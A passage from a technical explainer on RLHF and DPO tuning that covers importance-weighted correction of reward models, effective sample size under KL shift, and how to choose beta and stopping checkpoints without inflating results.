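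The theory behind the method assumes that actions are continuous with normally distributed noise, and that the true reward never changes abruptly between similar responses. But text is discrete, and a single wrong digit can make a correct solution wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could favour broad errors. A reward model that gives steadily higher scores to longer answers might be an example, because its error has no narrow peak for the penalty to avoid.

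### Correcting the reward model

Another approach lets the policy move and adjusts the reward model to match. Collecting new labels is the most direct way to do this, as the experiments with repeated rounds of tuning showed, but it is expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a correction that reuses the existing labels.

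Such a correction uses importance weighting. If the reference policy generated both responses in each labelled pair, multiplying the pair's loss by $w(y_1)\,w(y_2)$, where $w = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, gives the same average loss as if the current policy had generated them. Training on the weighted loss therefore prioritizes the reward model's accuracy on the kinds of response that the policy now generates.

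The weights become very uneven as the policy moves, so a few pairs dominate. By a standard approximation, $n$ labelled pairs are then as informative as $n/(1+\chi^2)^2$ equally weighted pairs. With normally distributed rewards, this number equals $n\,e^{-4\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so 100,000 labelled pairs are as informative as about 13,500 equally weighted pairs at 0.5 nats, 1,800 at 1 nat and 34 at 2 nats.

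Developers can cap the largest weights, which makes the loss less noisy but no longer exactly right for the current policy. No weighting can recover information about responses that the reference never generated. When the policy is tens of nats from the reference, the existing labels can therefore correct for the shift only partly, and the reliable remedy is to label some of the policy's own responses.

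### Choosing beta and the stopping point together

A practical search starts with a few values of beta, each about three times the last, and a run with beta set to zero. Each run should save checkpoints often, especially early, because DPO performance can peak within the first quarter of an epoch. The search should compare these checkpoints as well as the final policies, since trying another stopping point requires only an evaluation, not the new training run that another beta would require.

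For every checkpoint, the developer records the KL distance from the original model, both per response and per token, using fresh samples from the current policy. The record should also include the KL estimator and where the penalty enters the training objective, because a value of beta is hard to interpret without them.

Developers then choose the best checkpoint using a measure that training did not optimise, such as human ratings or a reward model trained on separate comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues chose among their supervised models by reward model score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. This was reasonable because supervised training had not optimised that score. Once reinforcement learning starts to optimise it, the score is no longer independent. Developers need separate prompts to test older abilities and refusals.

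Plotting quality against KL distance for all the runs shows what the penalty contributes. If the curves coincide, beta only changes how fast the policy moves, and the developer can choose the beta that makes it easiest to stop near peak quality. If a penalised run has higher quality at the same distance, the penalty provides a benefit that early stopping cannot. Telling a real gap from noise requires runs with different random seeds.

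Choosing the best of many checkpoints also exaggerates its quality. Four values of beta with ten checkpoints each give 40 candidates. If all 40 were equally good and each score had an independent error of 3 percentage points, the top scorer would appear about 6 points better than it was. The exaggeration is usually smaller in practice because checkpoints from one run share some of their errors, but the developer should still retest the few best candidates on new prompts. If the new scores are too close to separate them, the evidence on overshooting favours the one nearest the original model.
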